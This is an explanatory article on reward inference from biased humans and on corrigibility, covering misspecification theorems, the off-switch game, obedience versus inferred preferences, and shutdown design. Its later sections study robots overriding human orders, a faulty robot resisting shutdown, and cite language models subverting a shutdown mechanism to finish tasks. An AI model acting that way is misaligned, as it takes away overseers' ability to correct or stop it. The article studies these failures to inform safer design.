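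Log-concavity can also fail without any contrived bias. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up from the centre is best if theta is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. When the robot sees the human go up, theta could be in either range, and a slight error in the robot's model of the human could move its estimate from one range to the other. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

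### False beliefs and short-sightedness

For two particular biases, Hong and colleagues worked out how large the divergence can be. Both the human and the robot's model use the softened planner of maximum causal entropy. If the human has false beliefs about what actions do, then

weighted policy divergence ≤ 2|A| R_max Δ_P / (1 − γ)²

|A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. Δ_P measures the false belief. For each state and action, one adds up the differences between the next-state probabilities the human believes in and those the robot assumes, and Δ_P is the largest total. If the human is short-sighted, with a discount factor of γ* where the robot assumes γ̃, then

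weighted policy divergence ≤ 2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

Both limits are proportional to the size of the bias, but they are very loose. With 5 actions, a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a Δ_P of 0.1, the first limit is 2 × 5 × 0.1/0.01 = 100. But under these assumptions the divergence between two such policies can't exceed about 21, because the values of two actions never differ by more than 20. The first limit is therefore informative only if Δ_P is below about 0.02. It is loose partly because the proof adds up the errors over all the actions when the largest error would be enough. Correcting this removes the factor of 5, but the resulting limit of 20 is still close to the maximum. The second limit is 50 if the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and the human's is 0.8.

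These figures limit only the divergence. To limit the reward error, one still has to multiply them by 2/c.

### Tests in grids, a landing game and with ten people

Hong and colleagues' experiments give a better idea of the errors to expect. Their first simulations used three eight-by-four grids with lava to avoid. The human could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and the robot had to infer the goal's value from a range of 1 to 4. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. One simulated human underestimated this rate and so took dangerous routes to the goal. Another discounted the future too heavily and preferred the waypoint.

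As the biases grew stronger, the divergence and the reward error rose together, and a small divergence always came with a small error. The divergence predicted the error better than the size of the bias did. In one grid, the same false belief caused much more reward error than in the others, and it also changed the human's behaviour more.

Hong and colleagues' second set of simulations used a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, where theta was the horizontal position of the landing pad. One simulated human misjudged how much the thrusters would accelerate the craft. Another was still learning the game, which they simulated by stopping a learning algorithm early. The results followed the same pattern as in the first set.

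Ten people then played the game with simplified controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate all ten players together and treated it as the true human policy. The robot's model was a mixture of this network and a near-optimal player. The error in the pad's inferred position shrank as the network's share of the mixture grew.

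This last test was bound to give a good result at the far end of the scale, where the robot's model was identical to the policy that produced the data. In practice, researchers don't correct all of a human model's errors together. They might, for instance, add impatience but leave out optimism when the two had been cancelling each other, which could make the inferred reward less accurate. The robot also inferred only a single number in every experiment, which leaves little room for two very different rewards to explain the same behaviour.

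### When two rewards count as the same

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares the true and inferred rewards by whether they lead to the same decisions in a given environment, not by the distance between their parameters. Two rewards are equivalent under the weaker standard if they have the same optimal policies, and under the stricter one if they rank all policies in the same order.

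Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards meet the stricter standard exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The first change multiplies every reward by a positive number. The second is potential shaping, the change involving Φ described earlier, which moves reward between successive states. The third applies when an action has several possible outcomes, and it raises the reward for one outcome and lowers it for another so that the action's average reward stays the same.

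They then worked out which human behaviour a robot using each standard model can misinterpret without harm. They assumed that the robot knows the human's whole policy, as it would after unlimited observation.

| Robot's human model | Real behaviour that still gives the right optimal policies | Real behaviour that still gives the right order of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None that departs from the model | None, and even optimal behaviour is usually not enough |
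| Boltzmann-rational | The human sometimes takes every action, and in every state takes the best one most often | Boltzmann-rational with a different beta, which may depend on the reward |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Maximum causal entropy with a different noise level, which may depend on the reward |

If the robot only needs the best policy, the Boltzmann model therefore tolerates any pattern of human error, as long as the human makes the right choice more often than any one error. The human who takes the doughnut at 40 lunches in 100 meets this condition, but the tempted eater does not. The robot can learn the right choice from a human who meets the condition, because it learns to always do what the human does most often.

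On the stricter standard, almost any bias does harm. Suppose a human values salad at 1, soup at 0.5 and a doughnut at 0, but often chooses the doughnut over the soup when there is no salad. A robot could learn correctly that salad is best but conclude wrongly that the doughnut is second. It would then choose the doughnut over the soup for the human when salad is unavailable.

### Tiny errors in the discount factor or the dynamics

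The same paper shows that, under all three standard models, a robot can't be sure of finding the right optimal policies if it is wrong about the human's discount factor or about how the environment works. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) later showed that even a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, as Skalse and Abate had earlier presumed it would.

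To do so, they used STARC, a distance between rewards that reflects the decisions the rewards lead to. STARC first replaces each reward with its shortest version, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared values and versions differ only by potential shaping or by shifts between an action's outcomes. It then divides each result by its length, so that scale no longer matters, and takes half the Euclidean distance between the two. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 if one reward gives every policy the same value and the other doesn't.

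For the three dishes, the first step amounts to subtracting the average. The true values of 1, 0.5 and 0 become 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and dividing these by their length gives 0.71, 0 and −0.71. If the robot infers 1 for salad, 0 for soup and 0.5 for the doughnut, the same steps give 0.71, −0.71 and 0. The STARC distance is 0.5, although both rewards rank salad first. The distance also limits how much a robot can lose by following one reward when the other is true, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

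Skalse and Abate proved that if the robot's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the distance between the true and inferred rewards can be at least 0.5, except in an environment where actions make no difference.

A small error in the assumed discount factor can cause an arbitrarily large error in the value of an option. Suppose the human's discount factor is 0.9, and a loan brings a reward of 900 now and a penalty of 1,000 at the next step. Its value is 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so the human behaves as if the loan were worthless. With an assumed discount factor of 0.89, its value would be 10, and with 0.91 it would be −10. If everything else in the human's life is worth about 1, an error of 10 in either direction outweighs all of it. A loan a hundred times larger would still be worth nothing to the human, but the error would be 1,000.

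The same is true of errors about the dynamics. Suppose the human wins 1,000 if a coin lands heads and loses 1,000 if it lands tails. The bet is worth 0 on average if the coin is fair, but 20 if it lands heads 51% of the time.

The reward error can cancel out. A robot that wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.89 will infer a penalty of about 1,011 instead of 1,000 from the human's indifference to the loan. If it then plans with 0.89 in the same environment, it will also be indifferent to the loan. For a Boltzmann-rational human, the errors in the discount factor and the reward cancel exactly, and the robot makes the right choices. They no longer cancel if someone uses the inferred reward with the correct discount factor. If the human's short-sightedness is itself a mistake, cancelling does not help, because the robot repeats the mistake.

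### The limits of a correct model

Even with a perfect human model, the learned reward can be wrong in a new environment. A correct Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy model and unlimited data are enough to rank all policies correctly in the environment where the robot learned. But Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, whatever the human does, at least two rewards fit the behaviour perfectly but have a STARC distance of 1 once the discount factor changes or the dynamics change, even in a single state. The hidden loans and bets are again the cause, because the human's behaviour gives no evidence about them.

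These results describe the worst case. A robot with good reason to believe that people's rewards don't contain enormous rewards and penalties that cancel out exactly could exclude such reward functions from the start. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions the extreme case in which only one transition in the environment carries a reward. The discount factor then no longer affects which policy is best, so an error in it does no harm. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but point out that the limits must not exclude the true reward.

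### Whether the two groups disagree

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues on the grounds that squared distance doesn't reflect decisions, a single best-fitting reward rarely exists in practice, and nobody has shown when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues had acknowledged all three as limitations. The lunch example, where theta is again the amount by which the salad is better, shows how much the choice of measure matters.

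| True theta | Inferred theta | Squared error | STARC distance | Reward lost per lunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0004 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | −0.85 | 3.4 | 1 | 1 |

The robot in the third row has almost no squared error but the largest possible STARC distance. It serves the wrong dish every day, but the human hardly cares which dish it serves. This indifference doesn't lower the STARC distance, which measures the loss as a share of the most the human could lose.

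Another of Skalse and Abate's theorems also relies on near-indifference of this kind. If the salad is better by 0.01, a human with a beta of 1 chooses it 50.25% of the time, and if it is worse by 0.01, 49.75% of the time. A change of half a percentage point in behaviour therefore reverses the inferred reward. They proved that every human model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward has this weakness, so no limit on the error in the policy can guarantee a STARC distance below 1. Hong and colleagues' theorem still holds because the reversal isn't a large error under the measure it uses.

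The theorems also make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best. This fails if theta lists the reward for every state, action and outcome, because adding a loan then changes theta without changing the human's behaviour. The probability of each action is constant in that direction, so c is 0 and the bound of 2/c times the divergence is infinite. Their theorem therefore applies to a robot that already knows the form of the reward and has a few numbers left to learn, while the theorems on discounting and dynamics apply to a robot that knows almost nothing about the reward.

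The two groups agree about new environments. Hong and colleagues measured distance between parameters because some environments would amplify any small error in the reward, which makes a general guarantee about performance impossible.

They still disagree about what a designer should expect. Hong and colleagues consider the bad cases contrived. Skalse and Abate think the lack of a guarantee seriously challenges learning people's preferences from their behaviour, and they advise designers to check inferred rewards carefully and combine them with other evidence. The worst cases in both sets of proofs do look contrived, which supports Hong and colleagues' view. This suggests that small errors in the human model are usually harmless, but the errors in current models may not be small. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a robot that treated the human's bias as plain noise could do worse than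 one that learned nothing. In the 2026 simulations by Tung and colleagues, a learner with the wrong model of risk continued to have higher regret as the data grew.

### Options the human never considered

A robot can also be wrong about which options the human was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes they also saw the cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

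Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four grids with patches of lava. The human demonstrated the best path among those they considered, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set. The table gives the average reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the human's real options. A negative figure means the mistake helped.

| Options the robot assumes | Did the human consider the best option? | Average loss |
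|---|---|---|
| Only some of the human's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the human's options and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the human's options and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the human's options and others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the human's options and others | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was 0 in every row, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. In the last row, a few large losses raised the average. The worst of its 24 trials lost 24.7, and the standard deviation was 6.4.

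The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the human's set with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain if the human would choose the same path from either set. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average loss is therefore zero if each pair of sets is as likely as the reverse pair. But the designer of a particular robot makes only one of these mistakes, and that one can still do harm.

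Severe errors occur when the human's choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes were available. Suppose a human who dislikes lava knows only two paths, one crossing two squares of lava and one crossing three, and takes the first. The robot believes the choice was between paths with zero, one and two squares. It gives even odds to lava being worth −1 or +1 per square to the human, and uses a beta of 1. After seeing the choice, it is 88% confident that the human likes lava. If it had known the real options, it would have been 73% confident that the human dislikes lava.

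Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. In this example, considering all four paths reduces the error, but the robot is still 73% confident that the human likes lava because it believes that the human turned down a path without lava.

They also tested one realistic bias. The simulated human took the word "goal" to mean the place where a path must end, and so never considered a path that avoided the lava by stopping elsewhere. The robot assumed the human had considered and rejected such a path, and lost 0.67 as a result.

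Overlooking an option is a large error by Hong and colleagues' measure. For the human with two lava paths, the divergence from the four-path model is 2.1, about five times that of the tempted eater. With the three-path model, the divergence is infinite because the robot rules out a path that the human might take. Their proportional bound therefore doesn't guarantee a small reward error in either case, even though the robot is right about how the human chooses among the options they notice.

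### An experiment that would settle the matter

Skalse and Abate's argument is mathematical, and Hong and colleagues used data from ten players to clone one policy, with only one number to infer. The disagreement is now about how often bad cases arise with people's actual biases and rewards, in the environments robots actually move to. A larger experiment could measure this.

Several hundred people would play a game in which their pay depends on perhaps six features. The researchers would draw the weights of these features at random for each player and explain them beforehand. The game should provoke real biases, so some payments would arrive at once and larger ones a month later, some choices would be gambles, the controls would be slightly misleading, and some good options would be easy to miss.

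The researchers would then build a series of human models, from plain Boltzmann noise to detailed models of each bias, and measure each model's divergence on players it was not fitted to. A robot would use each model to infer a player's six weights, then play on that player's behalf in the original game and in new versions with different dynamics, delays and options. People who had not seen the inferred weights would design the new versions. The researchers would record how much of the available pay the robot loses.

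If the loss falls steadily as the models predict people better, in both the original game and the new versions, then Hong and colleagues are right in practice. If it falls in the original game but stays large in the new versions, even with the best models, then Skalse and Abate's warning applies to ordinary people and not just to worst cases. Better prediction may not bring a better estimate of the reward. When Kim and colleagues modelled the foresight of 52 pedestrians, they predicted actions much better but inferred nearly the same reward as before.

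Assigned weights won't produce a craving, so temptation needs a separate test with something like real lunches. Participants would rank the dishes a week before the meal and again a week after, and the researchers would score the robot's choices against each ranking. If the same human model does best on both, it doesn't matter which ranking represents the true reward. If different models do best, the researchers will have to decide which ranking to trust, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that observing more behaviour can't settle that question.

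## Whether a robot should defer to a human it knows to be biased

The reward a robot has inferred will eventually conflict with what the human tells it to do. The tempted eater may ask for a doughnut when the robot believes they value salad, or someone may reach for the off switch when the robot believes its plan is good. The robot can treat the instruction as a human error or as a sign that it has misjudged the human. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) repeats Soares and colleagues' definition of a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, despite the default incentives rational agents have to resist. A robot that overrides every instruction it considers biased is not corrigible by this definition.

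### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) reduces this conflict to a single decision. A robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The robot is designed to maximise U but doesn't know it exactly, whereas the human does. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

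Without the human's help, the robot can expect at most the larger of E[U] and 0. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if it is negative, so deferring is worth

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never less than either U or 0. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Even a robot highly confident in its plan therefore has a reason to leave the switch working.

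Human error weakens this result. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, the robot's gain from deferring is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

A robot that is certain of U can only lose by deferring to someone who errs. If it knows that an action is worth 1 and the human wrongly blocks it one time in ten, deferring is worth only 0.9 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

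For an uncertain robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they proved that

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. A correction occurs when the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is the gain from corrections depending on U, and the second is the loss they would cause if they were random. Suppose μ is 1 and the human misjudges U by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Deferring then gains 0.32 if σ is 2, but loses 0.02 if σ is 1 and 0.13 if σ is 0.5.

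The formula also shows that the robot should never defer to someone who, on average, is more likely to allow worse actions. The tempted eater, who accepts a doughnut more readily than a salad, could be such a person.

### Which errors the human makes

Assuming a normally distributed belief is only a convenience. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) lets the action's value be any random variable, and a case with two outcomes shows why the error rate alone is a poor guide. Suppose an action has value +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

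| Human | Overall error rate | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0% | 0.9 |
| Errs only by blocking good actions | 10% | 0.8 |
| Errs equally often on good and bad actions | 10% | 0.76 |
| Errs only by allowing bad actions | 10% | 0.4 |
| Errs only by blocking good actions | 20% | 0.7 |
| Allows every bad action and blocks some good ones | 20% | 0.3 |

Blocking a good action incurs a loss of 1, and allowing a bad one incurs a loss of 5. However, deferring to a human who errs only by allowing bad actions is never worse than acting at once, because a robot that acts at once would take every bad action anyway.

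If the human blocks a good action on a share x of all occasions and allows a bad one on a share y, deferring has an expected value of 0.9 − x − 5y. The robot does better by acting at once if x + 5y is more than 0.5. Since y can't exceed 0.1, an overall error rate (x + y) between 10% and 50% isn't enough to determine whether the robot should defer.

A Boltzmann-rational human mostly makes the less harmful kind of mistake. With a beta of 1, they err 24% of the time, nearly always by blocking a good action, and deferring to them is worth 0.65. Deferring to a human who has the same error rate but allows every bad action is worth only 0.26. A robot that knows how often its human errs, but assumes the errors are Boltzmann noise, will wrongly defer to the second human.

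### Obeying orders or acting on inferred preferences

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) compares two robots that receive a human order at every step. One always obeys, and the other treats the orders as evidence about the reward and then does what it believes is best, even if that means disobeying. The paper calls the second robot's reward minus the first's the "autonomy advantage".

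If its model of the human is correct, a robot that infers the human's preferences does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, because it could always choose to obey. The best robot provably obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it eventually follows only the orders that are optimal.

In the lunch example, the Boltzmann-rational human orders the salad 73% of the time, so an obedient robot earns 0.73 per lunch. An inferring robot learns that the salad is better, then serves it every day and earns 1 per lunch. The inferring robot's eventual advantage is larger when the human is more error-prone, but the robot also takes longer to learn.

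A wrong model of the human can reverse this, as it does for the tempted eater. An obedient robot earns 0.3 per lunch, while one that relies on the Boltzmann model earns nothing. A robot that modelled the temptation correctly would earn 1.

Milli and colleagues studied a different fault, in which the robot's model left out some features that the human cared about. Suppose someone orders an expensive dish because the cheaper one contains nuts. A robot that considers only price and taste will treat the order as a mistake. In their simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than those that always obeyed.

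A wrong beta was less serious. If the robot acts on the single reward that makes the orders most likely, changing beta only rescales that reward and leaves the best action the same. If the robot averages over its whole belief, a wrong beta can change its action, because beta determines how much weight the orders get relative to the prior. Neither result covers errors that consistently go in one direction.

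They also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period and checks whether it would have followed each order if that had been the only order it had ever received. A robot that uses the most likely reward should nearly always do so. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, the test helped the robots with missing features and did not hold back the others. It would not detect temptation, though, because a tempted eater's order for a doughnut, taken alone, is consistent with liking doughnuts.

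### When the human only looks biased

Overriding a biased human is justified only if the human really is biased. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show how a rational person can appear to make mistakes. The human in their model has two goals and no fixed way of trading them off, so some pairs of options are incomparable. When forced to choose between such options, the human weighs the goals slightly differently each time.

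Suppose a salad scores 1 for health and 0 for taste, and a doughnut the reverse. The human's weight on health averages 0.6 and varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. They pick the salad whenever the weight is above 0.5, which is about 84% of the time. A robot that assumes a single reward will conclude that they choose the worse option 16% of the time.

This matters because the paper also shows that a robot that is certain about the reward never finds it best to defer to a human who makes random errors, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) had proved earlier. Such a robot would therefore also override the rational human with two goals. Benavoli and colleagues suggest letting people answer that neither option is better, and having the robot learn a separate reward for each goal. They proved that deferring to a rational human is then never dominated, meaning no alternative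 is clearly better once both goals count.

The theorems allow for two kinds of human error: zero-mean, normally distributed noise and an inability to tell close options apart. They also assume that the human reports preferences honestly. They don't establish whether a robot should defer to a human with a persistent bias, such as a weakness for doughnuts.

A robot can also be too sure of what the human wants. In the block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a human who wants shape A can't correct a literal robot that initially gives A a probability below one third. A robot that expects the human to signal the goal avoids this problem, but their proof assumes a perfectly rational human.

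A rough calculation from their formulas shows that the more confident the robot is in the wrong goal, the more reliable the human must be to correct it. Each correct block is worth 1, each wrong one −1, and the human expects the robot to choose with a beta of 1. If the robot's starting belief in A is 0.2, the human's beta must be about 2.7 before the signal for A makes A the likelier shape. If the starting belief is 0.01, beta must be about 270. In that case, a human who wants B gains only 0.017 by avoiding the signal for A, so a slightly careless one would often send it by accident.

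Ignorance can also look like bias, because a human who lacks a fact known to the robot may switch it off when its planned action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human has all the relevant information. It finds that even a robot helping a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown when both play optimally. Letting the two communicate more never lowers their expected reward, but a limited channel can make the robot defer less.

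### When the robot has the wrong reward

The off-switch results assume that the true reward is among those the robot considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when it isn't. In its example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, or either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, or either 2 or 54.

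The faulty robot is still uncertain about theta, but it rates the risky action best at either value. It starts the action and continues when the human orders it to shut down. Under its reward function, no rational human would give that order, so it attributes the order to the small rate of random error it expects from people. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and theta is 1, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

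The mistake here is in the reward function, but Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem and that wrong discount rates would cause related ones. A wrong human model can also lead the robot to a confident false belief about the reward, as the sensitivity theorems in the previous section show. Carey argues that an off switch is meant for these cases, in which every other safeguard has failed, so it should not depend on the inference it is meant to correct.

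### Giving the robot more doubt

One reply is to make the robot more uncertain about its reward function. Suppose the faulty robot gives the correct reward function some probability. It believes the human always orders a shutdown when the action is bad, and does so by mistake one time in 200 when it is good. The robot will then obey if the probability it gave the correct function before the order was above about 0.6%. If it believes the mistake rate is one in five, this threshold rises to 18%. A robot that knows its human is error-prone therefore needs much more doubt about its own reward function to remain corrigible.

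Designers would also have to anticipate the sign error. Carey points out that the robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so too much doubt makes it less useful. They also found that encouraging deference reduces usefulness more when the robot has many actions to choose from.

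It is still much better for a robot to keep some uncertainty about the reward than none. Benavoli and colleagues simulated robots that learned from 30 noisy preferences. Over 1,000 runs, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the reward never deferred. Robots that kept even a rough approximation of a full belief made decisions close to those of the most accurate method.

Another reply is to look for robot policies that work well across a whole class of human behaviour, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested. This approach doesn't always produce more deference. In the two-outcome example, if the robot knows only that the human errs 20% of the time, deferring could be worth anything from 0.3 to 0.7. A robot that prepares for the worst case will act without asking, because acting is worth 0.4.

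The case for deferring is stronger if the robot also doubts its own estimate of whether the action is good. Suppose a good action is worth 1, a bad one −5 and not acting 0. The robot believes the action is good with probability 0.99, and the human errs at random 10% of the time. Acting is then worth 0.94 and deferring 0.886, so the robot expects to gain 0.054 by not asking. If the correct probability is 0.9, not asking loses 0.36 on average. If the robot is unsure which probability is correct, it should therefore defer unless it is at least 87% sure that it is 0.99. This supports the conclusion of Milli and colleagues that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable.

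### A switch that does not depend on inference

Designers can also require the robot to shut down on command, whatever it believes. In Carey's example, this raises the best average result to 0.9. The human orders the safe action and then a shutdown, so a working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0. But if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the shutdown command works, it will, and the average becomes negative again.

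Rewarding the robot for shutting down does not solve this, because a working robot would then shut down as well. The designer could instead give it exactly the reward it expects from continuing. This works if avoiding the command would lower the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it would raise that reward even slightly. Carey recommends a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, in a robot that has no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it. He considers such a design feasible but does not provide one.

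Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. A fixed bonus for complying isn't enough, because if the bonus is 10 and each task is worth 1, a robot with 11 tasks left will refuse to stop. Their robot compares its options by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and considers the tasks only to break ties, so no amount of work can outweigh the instruction.

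In this model, the robot chooses after the human has given or withheld the instruction, so the model doesn't cover a robot that acts beforehand to prevent the human from giving it. Benavoli and colleagues leave planning over time, and how to build such a robot, to later work. They assume that people may err about tasks but not about whether they want the robot to stop.

That assumption is more plausible for stopping than for most orders, but people do press switches by mistake. A robot with a fixed rule of obeying will stop even when the evidence of a mistake is overwhelming. The harm depends on what happens after the robot stops. Benavoli and colleagues compare stopping it to switching off an autopilot, which is safe if a qualified pilot is ready to take over.

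A robot that always stops when someone presses its off switch need not obey every ordinary order. If a person ordered salad a week ahead but was tempted at the last minute and asked for a doughnut, the robot could still serve the salad, and it would still stop if the same person pressed the switch. A self-driving car that followed this rule would also stop if a toddler pressed the switch, so its designers would have to put the switch out of the toddler's reach.

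## Whether the source of an error matters once its structure is known

A robot that hears a request for a doughnut may have misheard the word "salad", or it may have correctly heard a request that the human will regret. Everitt and colleagues say that the source of an error is unimportant in their standard model of reward corruption. The claim extends to other kinds of evidence, but only under exact conditions. A misread action and a real human mistake support the same inference about the reward if

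- both make every possible record equally probable under each hypothesis, and
- each hypothesis has the same prior probability in both cases.

Bayes' rule uses nothing else, so the robot's final belief must be the same.

For example, suppose a camera records what a human eats. In one case the camera works, but the human is easily tempted. They take the doughnut at 70% of lunches if they value salad and at 90% if they value doughnuts. In the other case the human always eats what they value, but the camera is faulty. It records a salad as a doughnut 70% of the time, and a doughnut correctly 90% of the time. If the robot starts with even odds and the record shows seven doughnuts in ten lunches, the odds that the human values salad are

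(0.7/0.9)^7 × (0.3/0.1)^3 ≈ 4.6 to 1

in both cases. A robot that assumed Boltzmann noise with a beta of 1 drew the opposite conclusion from the same ten lunches, because it had the wrong structure for the error.

The two sources have to produce matching records under every hypothesis about what the human values, not just the true one. Suppose the camera recorded 70% of all meals as doughnuts, whatever the human ate. If the human valued salad, the records would look like those of the tempted human. But they would look the same if the human valued doughnuts, so the robot could learn nothing from them.

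The condition on prior probabilities often fails, because some errors are more common than others. Suppose the record shows a doughnut every day, and the robot considers only one possible error, which would reverse every entry. If the human was equally likely beforehand to value salad more or doughnuts more, the probability that they value salad more, given the record, equals the prior probability of the error. That prior might be one in a thousand for a camera that swaps the two dishes and one in three for a strong weakness for doughnuts. The source therefore affects the inference through the prior, even when both errors produce identical records.

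### Errors in rows and errors in columns

The structure of an error also determines whether the robot can repair it. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Each row is a vantage point, a place from which the robot gathers evidence, and each column is an outcome the evidence is about. The sensors in the café and on the train are faulty and always show 1. The human overrates doughnuts everywhere.

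| Vantage point | Salad | Soup | Doughnut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Office | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Park | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Café (faulty sensor) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Train (faulty sensor) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| True value | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A faulty sensor corrupts one row, and even if two of the five rows are corrupted, the majority still gives the true values of salad and soup. The human's misjudgement corrupts the doughnut column, so all five rows give the same wrong value for the doughnut.

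Everitt and colleagues note that a robot can sometimes manage with fewer vantage points by identifying and excluding the corrupt ones. Here it could discard the café and the train, since their entries for salad and soup differ from those for the other places. That would not help with the doughnut, because the three remaining rows contain the same error.

Sensors and people can each spoil either rows or columns. A camera model that confuses doughnuts with salads spoils columns wherever the robot uses it. A human who is exhausted at the office and chooses carelessly there spoils a row. Temptation may spoil only the cells where the human is close to a doughnut. If that happens in two of the five places, the majority is still right about the doughnut, but if it happens in three, the majority is wrong. In each of these cases, whether voting works depends on the pattern of errors and not on whether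 a person or a machine caused them.

Everitt and colleagues recommend drawing on several kinds of evidence, noting that people learn their values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories, and their parents' judgements. Combining sources can correct a column if some of the evidence about doughnuts is free of the error. Stories written by people with the same weakness would only add another row with a 1 in that column.

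### Four questions about an error

Four questions cover most of what a designer needs to know about an error's structure.

| Question | Easier case and its remedy | Harder case and its remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Does it depend on the situation or on the outcome judged? | On the situation: compare evidence from other situations | On the outcome: find a different kind of evidence about that outcome |
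| Is it rare or pervasive? | Rare: use a majority vote, trimming or quantilisation | Pervasive: model the error, or learn it from examples with known rewards |
| Do people share it? | No: combine the judgements of many people | Yes: ask people who are known not to share it, or audit a sample |
| Does it respond to the robot's actions? | No: measure it once and correct for it | Yes: limit the robot's influence and keep measuring |

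An error with a narrow effect can still be hard to identify. A fear of one particular dish may affect only one outcome and one person, so other people's choices can reveal the dish's usual value. But those choices can't show whether this person dislikes the taste or is only afraid.

The last question matters most for a robot that acts on what it learns. Suppose a human who values salad takes a doughnut at 70% of lunches when doughnuts are in sight and at 10% when they are in a cupboard. If the robot leaves them in sight on half the days, the human takes one at 40% of lunches, and a robot that has measured this error rate can correct for it. If the robot then leaves them in sight every day, the rate rises to 70%. The correction for a 40% rate is now too small, and the robot may take the extra doughnuts as evidence that the human likes them.

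### The case for knowing the source

All of this assumes that the robot knows the error's structure. In practice it has usually seen the error in only a few environments, and knowing the cause helps to predict where else the error will appear. Suppose a canteen record shows too many doughnuts, either because the camera misreads dishes in dim light or because the human is tempted. In a brightly lit bakery, the camera would work properly but the temptation would be stronger. The canteen records may fit both explanations equally well, but in the bakery the robot should drop its correction if the camera caused the error and increase it if temptation did.

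A complete description of the structure would include what happens in the bakery, but a robot that has seen only the canteen can't get that description from its data and must infer it from an understanding of the cause. That understanding need not be precise. In the simulations by Chan and colleagues, a robot that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed noise.

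The source also determines whether someone can remove the error. A person who avoids salad because they wrongly believe it contains nuts may start eating it once the robot tells them the truth. A person who eats a doughnut out of temptation already knows what is in it, so the robot has no false belief to correct. The two people might have left identical records before the robot spoke, but they respond differently. Once the robot can provide such information, the two sources no longer predict the same observations, and the exact claim no longer applies. The robot can then use a person's response to test which source caused the error.

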